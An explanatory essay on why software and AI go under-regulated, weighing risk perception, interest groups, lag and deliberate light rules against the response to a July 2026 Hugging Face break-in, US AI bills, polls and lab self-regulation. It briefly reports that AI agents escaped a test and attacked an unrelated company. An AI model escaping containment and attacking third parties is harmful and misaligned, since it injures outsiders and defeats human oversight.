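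Strict rules for aircraft are weaker evidence, because a regulator who ignored public feeling and counted expected deaths would also regulate aircraft more strictly than payroll software. Cars are a better test because they kill many people but cause little dread. They have long had detailed safety rules, so dread can't be the only reason for regulation.

Another explanation is that organised interests usually beat scattered ones. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to act together because each member gains from the group's success whether or not they help. Suppose a rule would cost ten software companies $10 million each and save 20 million people $10 each, so the total savings would be twice the total cost. Each company would have good reason to spend millions opposing the rule, but hardly anyone would write a letter supporting it to save $10.

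The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that such rules can still pass when someone takes up the public's cause, often after a scandal. On this account, software could remain under-regulated even if the public were worried about it.

The card industry's security standard supports the interest-group explanation. Card fraud is not very frightening, but banks and card companies bear much of the loss and are well organised. They enforce their standard by contract, and it requires companies that handle card data to review their custom software before releasing it. A human reviewer must be someone other than the code's author. Few laws are so specific about code review. Workers who lose an hour's pay have no organisation that could impose a similar rule on payroll companies.

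Rules may also lag behind fast technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports a market of independent verifiers for AI, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties start more than five years later. The share of developers who used Claude Code at work doubled in about half a year. Lag is therefore a good explanation for the absence of rules on coding agents, but a poor one for payroll programs, which companies have sold for decades.

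Light rules may be a sound choice where companies and their business customers already bear much of the loss, because complying with rules takes money and time from other work, perhaps including better testing. Officials have often reasoned this way. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 amid worries about over-regulation, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The US government has opposed state rules on powerful AI models because it fears they would slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These decisions don't show that the officials were right.

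An alarming incident that does little direct damage can help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Where rules should be strictest | What should follow an alarming incident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | Hazards that people dread | New rules soon, aimed at the frightening part |
| Organised interests | Where the victims are organised | Little, unless producers want rules or someone rallies the public |
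| Lag | Older technologies | Rules, but years later |
| Sound choice | Where strangers bear the harm | Rules only if companies don't fix the problem themselves |

### After the July break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an incident, and probably a signal event, because AI agents had escaped a test and attacked an unrelated company.

Politicians reacted within days. On 23 July, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest AI developers. In a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, Representative Houchin cited that week's break-in as the kind of incident companies should not keep private. In August, Representative Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Axios was writing about panic over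 AI, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, from opposing parties, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

No law followed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that President Trump still opposed regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress in early December.

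| Proposal | Who would check the models | What else stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability when a model takes unintended actions against third parties |

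All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

The three proposals concern AI companies and their models. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could have helped Hugging Face, but none of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require a payroll company to test code that an agent wrote for it. This is what we would expect if risk perception shapes regulation, because the proposed rules address strange and frightening failures rather than dull ones.

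The history of the FRONTIER Act also hints that fear decided which part of a larger proposal moved first. The act grew out of a much longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which included support for maintainers of important open-source software and studies of its security (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The bill that lawmakers introduced in July was the draft's core on powerful AI models, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But they may have narrowed it simply because a short bill is easier to pass.

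The break-in also doesn't fully explain the bills, because a new AI ability had alarmed officials before any agent attacked a stranger. Lawmakers had published the June draft about seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock dates the change in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual hacking abilities (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

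The public was worried before July too.

| Poll | When | Say AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% |

These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters offered different answer options, and Pew's figure would be 75% without the 16% who said they were not sure. The polls differ too much to measure a small change, but they give no sign that the break-in made many more people worried. Either the break-in didn't work as a signal for the wider public, or most people who could be alarmed already were.

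People also wanted rules before the break-in. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey published about six months before the November elections, nearly two thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Miami Herald. Annenberg found that 83% of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative held this view, as did 43% of those who expected them to be very positive. People who fear AI are therefore more likely to want rules, and the link is clearer than in the 2013 repeat of the psychometric study, but much of the demand comes from people who aren't especially afraid.

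The interest-group explanation predicts strong public demand without a law, but the details don't fit the usual story of producers defeating the public. Senator Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One reason was probably that it would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Bullock thought it the best federal plan so far, but harmful on balance because of that override.

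Trump's stated objection was that slowing down would help China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Competing with China is a widely shared aim that goes beyond helping one industry. AI also gave neither party much of an advantage with voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A politician who blocks a popular rule risks less if voters don't expect the other side to do better.

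In the meantime, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment in September to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described this as continued self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

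A supporter of light rules could say the system is working as it should, because the companies at fault are fixing the problem faster than Congress could have made them. A critic could answer that promises mainly help companies avoid enforceable rules. Representative Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). How much the auditors are allowed to examine and publish will show which view is closer to the truth. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does, so the government is less hands-off than it sounds.

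Five months is too short to rule out lag. The newly elected Congress, which meets in January 2027, may still pass one of the proposals. A law covering only the most powerful models would support the risk-perception explanation, though the industry's own wish for rules could produce the same law. If the proposals keep failing while worry stays high, that would support the interest-group explanation. Neither outcome would be much evidence about payroll programs, which none of these bills are meant to fix.

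### When fear produces too many rules

Fear can also lead to rules that cost more than they are worth. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared public and expert views of health risks in the late 1980s. The public put radioactive waste and nuclear accidents among its top concerns, but the agency's experts did not rank either as a serious risk. The experts worried about indoor radon and other indoor air pollution, which the public put last. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's priorities. This suggests that a country can over-regulate some hazards while neglecting others.

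Sunstein's explanation relies partly on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. In Slovic's studies, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from stroke and asthma. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran had earlier described how alarm spreads through what they called an availability cascade. People repeat an alarm because others seem alarmed, or because doubting it makes them look callous. Each repetition makes the danger seem more likely, and officials then respond to the alarm.

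In the months after July 2026, politicians kept returning to one strange incident that had done little known damage. The resulting rules could do harm. If a government has to approve each powerful model, it might delay models that find and repair vulnerabilities, and people whose data leaked in the meantime would not know that the delay had hurt them.

But this case differs from Sunstein's examples because many experts on powerful AI are as worried as the public, whereas experts were calm about the nuclear waste that the public feared. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to help make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Experts can also set off a cascade among themselves, and company leaders may have commercial reasons for wanting rules.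 Still, when experts and the public share a worry, it is harder to dismiss it as a mistake about the size of the risk.

The availability heuristic also predicts that alarm fades. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but fewer do as the memory weakens. If alarm about AI fades the same way, Congress may have only a short time to act, which gives sponsors a reason to pass a bill quickly, before anyone has estimated what it would cost.

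Sunstein concludes that regulators should generally follow the evidence, not public fear. Slovic is more sympathetic to the public's concerns, such as whether people chose to run a risk. For ordinary software, the two views lead to similar conclusions. Under Slovic's approach, it matters that the underpaid workers never chose the payroll program. Sunstein's would count their lost wages and the hours that millions of people lose to outages, if regulators added up all the harm and not only the deaths. A regulator who counted all of it might ask for less than the toughest AI bills would require, but for more testing of the everyday software that people depend on.
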